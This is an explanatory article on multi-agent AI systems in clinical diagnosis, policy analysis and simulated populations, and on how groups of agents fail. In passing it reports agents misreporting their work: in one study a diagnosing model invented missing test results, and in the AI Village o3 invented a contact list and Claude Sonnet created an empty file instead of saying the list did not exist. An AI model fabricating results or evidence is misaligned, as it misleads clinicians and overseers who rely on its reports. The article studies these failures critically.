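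The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital records, and covered eight conditions seen in emergency departments, such as appendicitis and pneumonia. A second AI agent played the patient and answered from the documented history. That agent was part of the test and would not exist in a hospital, so MIRA is a single agent with many tools. It is still a useful example of how much one agent can do.

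In a direct comparison on 311 cases, MIRA diagnosed 87.8 per cent correctly, compared with 78.1 per cent for four board-certified physicians and 71.1 per cent for a second group of six physicians, four of whom were still in training. MIRA also requested 53.5 per cent of the procedures that the patients had undergone, while the board-certified group requested 38.3 per cent. A physician who checked 56 of MIRA's cases found no serious drug interactions, allergy mismatches or unsafe kidney doses. The most common error in MIRA's 468 prescriptions was in the route of administration, which was still correct in 97 per cent of them.

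It is less clear how much of MIRA's lead reflects better judgement. MIRA requested 51.1 per cent of the blood tests in the original records, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3 per cent. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), said that the extra information could explain the higher accuracy. In a real department, staff would have to draw that blood and follow up every slightly abnormal result. The physicians did, however, order slightly more imaging than MIRA.

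Xing also pointed out that MIRA did best on conditions with clear test results. In the full set of 574 cases, it diagnosed appendicitis correctly 98.6 per cent of the time, but pneumonia only 72.4 per cent and urinary infections 77.6 per cent. The physicians also found those two conditions harder.

The peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* covers an earlier version, when the agent was called AIDOC and the six-person group was the only human comparison. One referee noticed that AIDOC scored 94.6 per cent on matching the patients' existing medicines, while the doctors scored 5.1 per cent. AIDOC's software instructions required it to list every drug, whereas a doctor who wrote the sensible "Continue home meds" scored zero. Another objection was that none of the physicians was certified in emergency medicine. Ferber and colleagues note in the published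 paper that Germany has no separate specialty for it and that junior doctors usually staff these departments, which makes the group realistic for Germany but not very representative of emergency specialists elsewhere.

A third referee objected that the researchers had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous. Emergency doctors cannot exclude such patients, and doing so probably helped MIRA, which had eight possible conditions to recognise and no patient with two problems at once. The referee also thought the task suited an AI agent better than a doctor, because it reduced medicine to entries in a record. This second objection applies equally to MAI-DxO's typed exchanges.

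Every patient in the main test had needed admission, so Ferber and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 80 constructed cases, in about half of which the patient could safely go home. A modified MIRA admitted every patient who needed admission. It also admitted some who could have gone home: 6 of 20 with a blood clot in the lung and 3 of 22 with pneumonia. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer than sending home one who needs hospital care, but it fills beds and exposes people to the risks of a hospital stay.

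MIRA's diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the researchers changed the simulated patient's sex. The drop was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six such changes, and they describe MIRA's performance as stable. But the result deserves more concern than it received, because an experiment with only 80 cases per change could easily have missed a real difference, and 10 points is about the size of MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians.

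### AMIE: two agents over three visits

The other *Nature* study tested a real division of labour between agents. AMIE is a Google research system that converses with patients. In an earlier study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, it outscored primary care physicians on diagnosis across 159 cases played by actors. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extended AMIE to managing an illness over several visits, when treatments may fail and new test results arrive.

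A dialogue agent talks to the patient and replies within seconds. It also keeps a summary of the patient and a differential diagnosis from one visit to the next. A slower management agent retrieves relevant clinical guidelines, drafts four treatment plans and merges them into one, with a citation for each recommendation. The dialogue agent consults the management agent during the conversation and uses the latest plan to decide what to ask next.

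Because the two agents run at different speeds, the plan can be a few exchanges out of date. A patient might mention an allergy while the dialogue agent is still following a plan made before the allergy came up. The Google team acknowledged the lag to a referee and described it as a tradeoff for keeping the conversation quick. The dialogue agent always has the full transcript, and the management agent bases its final plan on everything the patient has said, so the lag mainly risks affecting the questions asked during the conversation.

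The test compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each with three visits. Actors played the patients by text chat, and specialists rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written them. They judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95, 96 and 98 per cent of cases at the three visits, against 72, 80 and 81 per cent for the physicians. The physicians did not do significantly better on any of the 15 measures of plan quality. The largest gap was in the precision of treatment recommendations, where AMIE scored 95 or 96 per cent at each visit and the physicians scored between 62 and 67 per cent.

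*Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, by the cardiologist Eric Topol, gives an example of what precision meant. A physician wrote that the patient should have an antibiotic. AMIE named amoxicillin, gave the dose and the number of days, and added a check for penicillin allergy. The extra detail is useful, but some of the gap may reflect how fully each side recorded its plan, much as with the home medicines in the MIRA review. In practice, a prescribing system would prompt the physician for the dose and often suggest one, and a pharmacist might check it. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that their study had neither a prescribing system nor a pharmacist.

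The scoring also rewarded agreement with guidelines, which AMIE was designed to follow. The guidelines were British, while the physicians practised in Canada and India. The physicians had access to the guidelines and unlimited time after each consultation, but AMIE could work through hundreds of pages in about a minute. Topol doubts that following guidelines so closely is always good for patients, since guidelines take little account of an individual's fears, costs or past experience, and some are based more on expert opinion than on evidence.

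According to the peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, one referee read some of the physicians' conversations and found one of them "highly questionable". In that conversation, about a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the physician had jumped to the conclusion without asking further questions. Other doctors shared the concern when the referee showed it to them. The referee found a second conversation much more typical of a doctor, but if many of the human consultations were like the first, AMIE outperformed a poor standard. The referee also tried AMIE and found it slow, with a long list of questions more like a medical student's than a clinician's.

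This referee had also noticed that AMIE, while reasoning about a patient with depression, planned to teach the patient the warning signs of heart attack and stroke, which had nothing to do with the case. The Google team replied that the error never reached the final plan. However, Liévin and colleagues have not measured how often such hidden errors occur, and they cite such errors as one reason why AMIE is not ready for clinical use.

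### When the group adds little

A referee on the AMIE paper asked whether the system's abilities came from how its agents were arranged or from a better underlying model. The answer seems to depend on how good the model is.

The MAI-DxO panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models that Nori and colleagues tried, and weaker models gained most. With o3, the panel without a budget raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, from 78.6 to 81.9 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. But it clearly cut the cost of testing, by about 40 per cent.

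Combining several panels did produce a significant gain over o3, to 85.5 per cent. But the panels had several attempts and o3 had only one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. The model working alone also received less guidance, little more than an explanation of how to order tests and ask questions. A single agent told to keep a ranked list of possible diagnoses, look for contrary evidence and watch the cost might have closed much of the gap. That would fit Anthropic's experience that a single agent with better instructions can match an elaborate group of agents.

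AMIE's results support the same conclusion. Its structure of agents substantially improved the history-taking of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model Google built it on, but the researchers found little or no improvement when they gave the same structure to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Software scored these simulations, so this evidence is weaker than the specialists' ratings. On a set of 600 questions about medicines, general models such as GPT-5 and o3 performed about as well as AMIE. The general models were given the relevant drug labels, while AMIE had to search for its information, so the comparison slightly understates AMIE's performance.

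The most likely explanation is that a panel or a second agent makes a weak model do things that a stronger one does unprompted, such as consider alternatives before settling on an answer. If so, the advantage of a group over a single model will keep shrinking for this kind of task as models improve. Topol already calls the models in both *Nature* studies obsolete. The advantage of access to good information seems likely to last longer, and a hospital can give that access to a single agent. Retrieving guidelines improved the management agent's plans, and both AMIE and the physicians answered more medicine questions correctly when they could look things up.

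### From solved cases to real patients

There is less evidence from patient care, and it is less favourable. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Xing said that Google had tested AMIE with real patients before the *Nature* study, and that the doctors' care plans were more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. The *Nature* study again used actors and did not address that finding. Practicality is hard to test with actors because they do not have to fill or pay for their prescriptions.

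OpenAI and Penda Health have deployed an assistant in live primary care, where it acts as a safety net and offers suggestions to physicians during routine work. Ferber and colleagues describe it as non-autonomous, so it is much closer to a second opinion than to a group of agents that investigates on its own.

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025) compared Doctronic, a multi-agent system, with clinicians on real urgent-care consultations held by video or phone, which are closer to everyday practice than the difficult journal cases. It concluded that their clinical decisions were comparable. The comparison was retrospective and nobody acted on the system's advice, so it can show whether the system would have agreed with the clinician, but not how patients would have fared if its advice had been followed.

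Some of the more elaborate designs are in radiology. A group at the Mayo Clinic designed a sequence of nine agents for injured patients, which starts by choosing a scan and ends by alerting the clinician to critical findings such as bleeding. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* calls the design coherent but notes that it was a proof of concept without prospective validation, meaning that no one had tested it on new patients as they arrived. The same review lists a system for reading chest X-rays and spine scans that completed 90 to 96 per cent of its tasks. This rate does not measure accuracy, since an agent can finish a report and still miss a fracture.

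A correct answer from the system helps a patient only if it changes their care. The doctor may have already reached the same diagnosis, or may see the right suggestion and reject it. Sometimes there is no better treatment to offer. A hospital also has to weigh any gain against the unnecessary biopsies and admissions that the system causes, and the time staff spend checking its advice. Accuracy scores measure none of these effects, which could differ greatly between two hospitals that use the same software.

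Topol proposes a randomised trial that would assign patients to AI care from start to finish, to clinicians alone, or to clinicians working with AI, and compare their outcomes. He does not expect it soon, because it would be large and hard to fund, and the models improve so quickly that the version tested would probably be out of date before the results came in.

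## Policy analysis and simulated populations

Policy advice is harder to check than a medical diagnosis. A later test can often confirm or refute a diagnosis, but a government that adopts one policy never sees what effects the others would have had. How much this matters depends on which of two jobs the AI agents are doing.

Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into its centre. One group of agents could do a policy analyst's work by searching for evidence from other cities, summarising residents' letters, and drafting and criticising three versions of the charge. Another group could be a simulated population, in which each agent gets a description of a resident, such as a nurse who drives in for night shifts, and predicts how that person would travel or vote.

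If an analyst agent claims that a congestion charge cut traffic elsewhere by a fifth, an official can look up the study. A simulated nurse's objection to a proposed charge has no such source, so the official can only properly check it by asking real nurses, and the simulation was supposed to save that expense.

Some tools combine analysis with prediction. The British government's Parlex searched the parliamentary record, but its developers also promoted it as a "parliamentary vibe check" that would predict opposition from the government's own MPs, according to The Decoder's *UK government building AI suite nicknamed "Humphrey" to modernize public services*. Officials can check a quotation from an MP's old speech against the record, but they can't check a prediction of what the MP will say next in the same way.

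### What governments use in 2026

Parlex belonged to Humphrey, a suite of AI tools for British officials. The suite's most important surviving tool for policy work is Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reported that officials estimated Consult could save 75,000 staff days a year, worth about £20 million. That appears to be all the time staff now spend on manual analysis, so it is better treated as an upper limit. The minister quoted in the same article spoke of saving "hundreds of thousands of pounds".

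Consult has some published test results, which use the F1 score. This score combines the share of a reviewer's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the reviewer finds, and its maximum is 1. On a call for views by the Independent Water Commission, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. So Consult labels responses about as consistently as people do. The score does not show whether ministers will hear about a good argument that only three people made.

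Other Humphrey tools have closed. Redbox had helped more than 5,000 officials summarise documents and draft briefings. Parlex was still in pilots in November 2025, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported that the department responsible had ended both by May 2026. It quoted the minister's explanation that "more modern, widely available platforms" had overtaken several of the closed pilots. Officials who want help with a briefing now presumably use a general commercial assistant.

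US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The count covers every kind of AI. FedScoop found that the largest categories were science, administration, IT, law enforcement and health, although agencies left the category blank for many entries. It also reported that the health department listed several tools as "agentic", but that more than half of the department's uses for 2025 were pilots or not yet deployed.

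The uses closest to policy advice are fairly modest. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot for first drafts of documents and briefings, with at most 100 users. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses agentic AI to categorise comments, according to a news report relayed in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Environmental Protection Agency has deployed a tool that ranks scientific literature for a review of air-quality standards. Its tool for finding the substantive points in public comments was still awaiting deployment, the National Law Review reported.

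AWS, Amazon's cloud business, proposes a more ambitious design in which one agent drafts a regulation and a separate compliance agent checks the citations and looks for legal weaknesses. The proposal is aimed at potential customers and is not evidence that any agency writes rules this way.

Simulated populations are still used mostly in research. Li, Das and Shirado wrote in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) that they knew of no policymakers who had integrated such simulations into their work, though their own project then became a small exception.

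### Predictions scored against real policies

Researchers have usually judged policy simulations by whether the results look plausible. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 such studies, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone. Its benchmark, released in September 2026, instead compares predictions with the public record for 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy instruments, most of them about AI and many of them American.

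The researchers give the model each policy's name and a summary without words that reveal the outcome, such as "enacted" and "vetoed". Some versions add earlier events and the past conduct of the organisations involved. The researchers withhold what happened afterwards and what experts wrote about the policy. The model has to predict whether the policy will pass, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it will materially affect, and whether each affected kind will gain or lose.

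Le and colleagues took several precautions to avoid testing models on answers that were already in their training data. Any training examples date from before 2024, and the test policies date from 2024 or later. The main model was a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021. For the headline results, human annotators coded the correct answers from cited evidence. A separate language model labelled thousands of additional cases for training.

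The most useful experiment compares a single model call with several groups of agents. The scores below are macro-F1 scores for predicting who gains and who loses. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for gains and the F1 for losses, so the more common outcome does not count for more.

| Arrangement | What each model call sees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Joint inference | The whole policy and every stakeholder | 0.77 |
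| Independent actors | One stakeholder's situation | 0.65 |
| One revision | The same, plus the other actors' positions | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of communication | The same, plus messages from other actors | 0.70 |

The single call did best, probably because gains and losses depend on how stakeholders relate to one another. A rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers and regulators, and an agent given only its own position can miss this. Independent agents were also worse at judging whether a policy affected them. A typical policy affected about five of the 34 stakeholders, but independent agents reported being affected far more often.

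Discussion between agents recovered some of the lost accuracy, but longer conversations did not reliably help. In runs of up to 20 rounds with two newer models, the macro-F1 score did not consistently improve on that of agents working alone. About 77 per cent of messages went to agents that already held the sender's position. In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports to China, ten agents exchanged 270 messages over ten rounds and none of them changed its stance. But when each agent held evidence that the others lacked, a single round of exchange improved the predictions. This setup is closer to a real meeting between ministries, where each department knows something the others don't.

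Training on a mix of human-labelled and machine-labelled past cases also improved a small open model's score, from 0.604 to 0.716. Le and colleagues call this their strongest approach to predicting gains and losses, but they tested it on a different set of cases from joint inference, so the 0.716 cannot be compared directly with joint inference's 0.77.

Predicting whether a policy would pass was a weak test, because a guess based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86 on balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for policies that passed and policies that failed). The model scored 0.80 when given only the policy and 0.89 when also given earlier events.

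Le and colleagues argue that groups of agents are still worth running because they show who might lobby or ally with whom. That is fair, but the alliances depend heavily on the instructions. In a larger version of the chip simulation, agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. An official who saw only the second run might conclude that a deal was achievable.

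### The simulated stadium

Li, Das and Shirado worked for 16 months with five members of a university's emergency preparedness team. Their first prototype simulated 100 students spreading misinformation online during a lockdown. The staff doubted its usefulness because they had no way to check it against real behaviour, much of which would happen in private chats. The project then switched to simulating a stadium evacuation at the annual graduation ceremony, which the team could watch.

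GPT-4.1 decided where each simulated person would try to go and what they would tell their friends, and ordinary software moved them around the stadium. The researchers then observed the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of the attendees were family and friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The simulation had included only students and coordinators, so the researchers added the families, which brought the total to about 13,000 agents. Three of the staff judged that the simulated crowd now moved like the real one on an ordinary day.

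The team used this version to compare emergency plans. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the simulated time to evacuate 80 per cent of the crowd by 23 per cent, while moving the coordinators made little difference. The proposal to open the exit went to a feasibility review, and the university had not yet acted on it. The university did adopt proposals to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones and to use different procedures for different emergencies.

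Li and colleagues did not observe a real emergency, and they acknowledge that fear might change how people coordinate. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. They did not compare their system with a conventional crowd model, which might have found the same exit without a language model.

A later tool, *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), let staff change the simulation while it ran. Five professionals from the same university team tested it in a simulation with 12,278 agents. They could move police officers, close exits, rewrite announcements and ask individual agents why they had taken a particular route. During a simulated shooting, one participant noticed agents with mobility needs crossing the whole stadium because only one exit was accessible to them. The team had not raised this problem in earlier discussion exercises.

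The same scenario also exposed a serious flaw. Agents stood in orderly groups during the attack because they tried to agree on a plan with their companions before moving. Another participant found the agents' interview answers too similar. The study had no comparison group, so a careful look at a map might have revealed the missing ramp just as well. Li and colleagues state that WhatIf is not meant to produce calibrated forecasts or final recommendations.

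### A referendum without voters

*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulated a vote on public transport in Chicago, with one agent for each of the city's 77 community areas. The 27 policies on offer combined three levels each of bus fare, sales tax and driver fee. Each agent received estimates of travel times and costs from a conventional transport model, then ranked its five favourite policies. The agents voted without communicating, so they were not a multi-agent system, although the study describes them as one.

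With GPT-4o, a policy combining a 75-cent fare, a 1 per cent sales tax and a 50-cent driver fee won all ten rounds. With Claude 3.5, that policy won four rounds, and a version with half the sales tax won the other six. When the agents also received local data on income and travel, no policy won rounds with both models.

The ten identical results are weak evidence of public support. Yan and colleagues had set both models to vary their answers as little as possible, so repeating the vote mostly showed that the software was consistent. A Houston version also produced the same winner in all ten rounds. They compared the results with the transport model's recommendations and found broadly similar priorities, except that the agents' votes were less favourable to taxes. They did not compare the votes with what residents of either city wanted.

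One comparison suggests that the number of agents contributed little. In the runs with local data, GPT-4o's 77 community agents chose one policy eight times and another twice. Agents told only to represent an average Chicagoan chose the same two policies with the same frequency.

### Why a thousand agents are not a thousand opinions

In the standard statistical description of this problem, a simulation has n agents, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. An error is the difference between an agent's answer and that of the person it represents. The errors are unrelated if r is 0, and every agent is wrong in the same way at the same time if r is 1.

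Averaging n independent answers divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n - 1)r. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give an equally reliable average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the effective size is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10. A poll of 10 independent people has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, compared with roughly 3 for a poll of 1,000. Adding agents barely helps because the effective size cannot exceed 1/r, so a million agents with the same correlation are still equivalent to about 10 independent people. If the correlation were 0.01, 1,000 agents would be equivalent to about 91.

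The value of 0.1 is an illustration, and the true figure will differ between models and questions. But some correlation is likely when one model plays every agent, as it is when copies of one model vote on a diagnosis. The agents may all share an aversion to taxes, for example, or a tendency to agree politely. Different personal descriptions can make the answers more varied without making them more accurate, because the link between, say, being a nurse and opposing a road charge still comes from the model.

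Better evidence about real people should help more than richer descriptions of them. In GPS-Bench, detailed profiles of stakeholders' interests improved two models' predictions but lowered a third model's score from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding examples of stakeholders' past behaviour gave more consistent results. Using several models could also make errors less correlated, though models trained on similar text may share many of them.

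### Risks in advice, and the case for using it anyway

A busy minister who reads in a briefing that "800 of 1,000 simulated residents support the charge" may mistake this for an opinion poll result. Reporting each model's results separately would at least show when the apparent consensus depends on the choice of model.

Language model agents that do analysts' work can cite reports that do not exist. If an official copies a claim based on such a citation into a briefing, later readers may treat it as established. A second agent can catch the false reference only if it tries to open the source, because the reference can look real in the draft.

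Both sorting tools and simulations can miss small groups. Suppose 12 of 10,000 responses to the city's consultation come from dialysis patients who are too weak to take a bus home after treatment. A sorting tool that files these responses under "cost" could still have an excellent overall score. A simulation may leave these patients out unless someone thinks to include them. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agents gave only positive explanations in all of Chicago's communities, while nearly a third of Claude's agents were neutral or negative. The researchers wonder whether GPT-4o's training underrepresented hardship.

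Agents may also never consider the best option. The simulated Chicagoans could choose only among 27 combinations of fares, taxes and fees, so none of them could propose a bus lane. Whoever draws up such a list has considerable power over the result. At the stadium, by contrast, a staff member suggested a gate behind the stage that the researchers had not considered. In the simulation, it worked less well than the north-west exit, and the team dropped the idea.

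That exchange shows how these systems can help. People supply the ideas, and the software tests them with little effort and little harm if an idea is bad. In their individual WhatIf sessions, the five participants ran 14 simulations and made 259 changes to them, far more than a team could rehearse with a real crowd. The results can be useful without being accurate forecasts, because if a simulation draws attention to a missing ramp, staff can check whether the ramp is missing.

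Criticism of drafts has the same advantage, because poor objections are much easier to spot than a wrong prediction of public support. An official who asks for ten objections to the driving charge can discard seven poor ones in a few minutes and may find that one of the others matters.

Even a good simulation would not do everything that public consultation does. Consultation brings in facts that the government does not have, such as where dialysis patients live and when their treatment ends. It also gives people a chance to object to a decision that will affect them, which even an accurate prediction of their objection does not do. However, consultations are slow and expensive, and the people who respond often have more time or stronger views than everyone else. A simulation could in principle represent residents who never respond.

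On present evidence, simulation is better used before a consultation, to find weak points in a proposal and decide whom to ask about them. There may also be legal reasons for this order. The Society of Environmental Journalists reports that former American officials warn courts could overturn rules because of how agencies used AI to prepare them. The officials were referring to tools that help agencies process comments from real people, and an agency that relied on simulated comments instead would probably be in a weaker legal position.

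## How a group of agents fails when each agent works

"A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents," Reid and colleagues wrote in their 2025 report. A single unsafe group of safe agents is enough to prove this claim, so it doesn't imply that groups usually fail more often than single agents, or that testing agents one at a time is useless.

In practice, an agent counts as safe once it has passed its own tests, meaning that its error rate is tolerable on material the testers chose. In a group, the agent gets its material from other agents, and Richard and colleagues point out that the group may never reproduce the test conditions. A group can therefore fail because its members' small error rates combine into a large one, and it can also fail when no member has made an error.

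### Six failure modes

The 2025 report describes six failure modes. It presents them as a selection rather than a complete list. The examples here are hypothetical.

- A cascading reliability failure starts with one agent's mistake, which later agents accept as fact. A record agent reads a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms. The dosing agent then calculates correctly for a child more than twice as heavy, and the final note gives no hint of a problem.
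- In an inter-agent communication failure, the message is true but the receiving agent interprets it wrongly. An army's engineering agent reports that a bridge is "usable", meaning for light trucks, and the route agent sends tanks across it.
- Monoculture collapse happens when agents share a model and therefore its blind spots. Three diagnostic agents all read a woman's nausea and tiredness as indigestion, because the model behind them tends to miss heart attacks without chest pain.
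- Conformity bias is the tendency of agents to adopt one another's answers. An agent in a policy group asserts confidently that a driving charge will ruin local shops. The other agents had mixed evidence, but they drop it from their drafts, and the briefing reports a consensus.
- Deficient theory of mind means that an agent does not take account of what another agent lacks or is about to do. A surveillance agent has a record of a faulty drone camera but sends the planning agent only the sightings. The planning agent has no reason to ask about the camera.
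- Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents pursue goals that conflict. One agent looks for savings in a region's transport budget and proposes cutting the bus to the hospital. Another looks for savings in the health budget and proposes closing village clinics. Both meet their targets, and the villagers lose their clinic and the bus they would have needed instead.

Monoculture and conformity are easy to confuse because both lead agents to agree on a wrong answer. Hiding the agents' answers from one another separates the two. It removes the pressure to conform, but agents with a shared blind spot will still give the same wrong answer. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues treat the two as different causes of one failure, "false consensus".

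Cemri and colleagues attributed about 37 per cent of the failures in more than 1,600 agent runs to breakdowns between agents, according to *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026). Most of the failures therefore had other causes.

### What small error rates add up to

Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and one failure spoils the result. If failures are independent, the task succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power of 10). With twenty steps, the figure falls to about 67 per cent. For the ten-step task to succeed 98 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time.

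The success rate could be higher than this calculation suggests, because later agents sometimes catch earlier mistakes. If they caught half of them, the ten-step task would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. But they may catch far fewer. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

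Voting is supposed to make a group more reliable than its members. Suppose three agents each judge whether a drug is safe for a patient, each is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases.

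Now suppose that the agents always give the same answer on half of the cases and err independently on the other half. The majority is wrong in 10 per cent of the first half and 2.8 per cent of the second, or 6.4 per cent of all cases.

| How the agents' errors are related | Majority is wrong | Chance of error when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.14% |
| Half shared | 6.4% | 5.8% |
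| Fully shared | 10% | 10% |

The last column matters more to the doctor, who sees only that the agents agree. About one in 730 unanimous verdicts is wrong if the agents' errors are independent, but about one in 17 is wrong if half the errors are shared.

Using different models should reduce the overlap, but perhaps not by much. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two wrong answers picked at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time.

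### The Optimization Paradox

The best-documented medical example comes from *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025), which used 2,400 real cases of acute abdominal pain from a single American hospital. Every patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel).

Three agents shared the work of diagnosis. The first requested physical examinations, blood tests and scans. The second labelled each blood result high, normal or low. The third produced a ranked list of diagnoses. A separate model only fetched the requested results from the patient's record.

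The researchers set aside 20 cases for a pilot and used another 1,190 to find the best model for each job. GPT-4o was best at gathering information, GPT-4.1 at labelling results and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis. The researchers combined these three models into a "Best of Breed" team, then compared it with 25 other teams and eight single agents on the remaining 1,190 cases. The table shows four of these systems.

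| System | Gathers | Labels | Diagnoses | Tests per patient | Guideline coverage | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Breed | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini | 3.6 | 0.46 | 67.7% |
| Same team, new gatherer | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini | 8.3 | 0.80 | 73.2% |
| Best single agent | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | 7.1 | 0.67 | 75.6% |
| Best team | Gemini | Gemini | GPT-4o | 6.5 | 0.71 | 77.4% |

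Coverage is the share of examinations, blood tests and scans recommended in clinical guidelines that the gatherer requested at least once, counted by category. The Best of Breed team did worse than 23 of the other 25 teams. It also made up test results in 165 cases, compared with five for the best team.

According to the error analysis, GPT-4o sometimes stopped before requesting an essential test, especially a scan in patients with pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order more tests, although its instructions did not allow this and the sequence had no way to return to an earlier step. It made up the missing results and based its diagnosis on them. Of the 174 cases that the best team got right and the Best of Breed team got wrong, 81 involved made-up results and 63 involved too little information.

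Bedi and colleagues propose that the agents were incompatible. Each family of models formats and phrases its output differently, so information may get lost when an agent receives work from an unfamiliar partner. As evidence, they report that teams with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for teams built on one model, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They also argue that their scores measured whether an agent followed guidelines but not whether it collected the information the diagnosing agent needed.

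The paper's appendix suggests a simpler cause, that GPT-4o was a poor gatherer. Four of the six teams with three different models used it in that role, which may explain much of their low median. A team of only GPT-4o agents had no mismatch between models and still reached only 71.0 per cent. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude as the gatherer raised the Best of Breed team's accuracy by more than five points, even though the new team also had three different models.

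The researchers chose GPT-4o for the job because it scored best on guideline coverage divided by the number of tests, a measure that rewards an agent for stopping early. To prevent extreme cases, they required coverage above 0.5, and GPT-4o reached 0.64 when it worked alone on the selection cases. In the Best of Breed team, its coverage fell to 0.46, which would have disqualified it.

Compatibility probably still mattered. When GPT-4o gathered the information, the two teams that used Gemini for diagnosis scored about 67.5 per cent, while teams that used other models for diagnosis scored between 70.6 and 71.9 per cent. Gemini seems to have performed worse with limited information, a weakness that was not apparent from its high score on the selection cases.

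The study covers four conditions at one hospital, and newer models have replaced the ones it used. But its practical point doesn't depend on the models. A hospital that buys the top-rated product for each stage of diagnosis could make the same mistake, because the ratings give little information about what one product needs from another.

### Sound parts, unsound plan

Joint inconsistency is harder to detect than a weak agent in the Best of Breed team, because every part is valid and the contradiction appears only when the parts are combined. Richard and colleagues give the example of a military plan in which separate subagents handle supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each subagent produces good work, but they assume different timelines and force positions.

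The island garrison example shows how such a plan can fail. The garrison needs fuel from a ship that must pass an enemy missile launcher. The supply subagent sends the ship at once, to enter the strait on day two, which is a good plan if the launcher is gone by then. The strike subagent schedules its attack for day three, when the right aircraft become available, and assumes it will have a fresh location for the launcher. The collection subagent sends a drone tonight, when the weather is best, and assumes any strike will follow within hours.

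A logistics officer, an air planner and an intelligence officer could each approve their part of the plan. But under the combined plan, the ship passes a working launcher on day two, and the attack on day three targets the place where the launcher was two days earlier. Testing each agent separately would reveal no error.

Human staffs make plans like this too, but the officers talk to one another while they work, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes, for example by asking when the ship sails. Richard and colleagues note that the orchestrator takes over this coordination, so the checking that happened in those conversations disappears.

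Structured handoffs, which Reid and colleagues recommend, are an easy way to fix part of the problem. Agents fill in fixed fields instead of sending free text. If each subagent had to enter a start time and the events its plan depends on, ordinary software could find the conflict between day two and day three, though it could not find a conflict over an assumption that had no field.

### How a claim gains authority

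When agents pass a claim along, it can start to look better supported than it is. Suppose that a resident writes to a city that a driving charge cut traffic elsewhere "by something like a fifth". An agent that summarises letters shortens this to "a 20 per cent cut". A drafting agent, which sees only the summary, writes that evidence from other cities shows a 20 per cent cut. A reviewing agent then finds the figure in two documents and treats them as two sources. The uncertainty disappeared in the summary and the resident disappeared in the draft, so the review counted one guess twice. (An attacker could also plant such a claim on purpose.)

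A real case occurred in 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest in which agents from several companies shared a chat and a file system. Four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that the four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list, and that each spent more than eight hours on it before a person stepped in.

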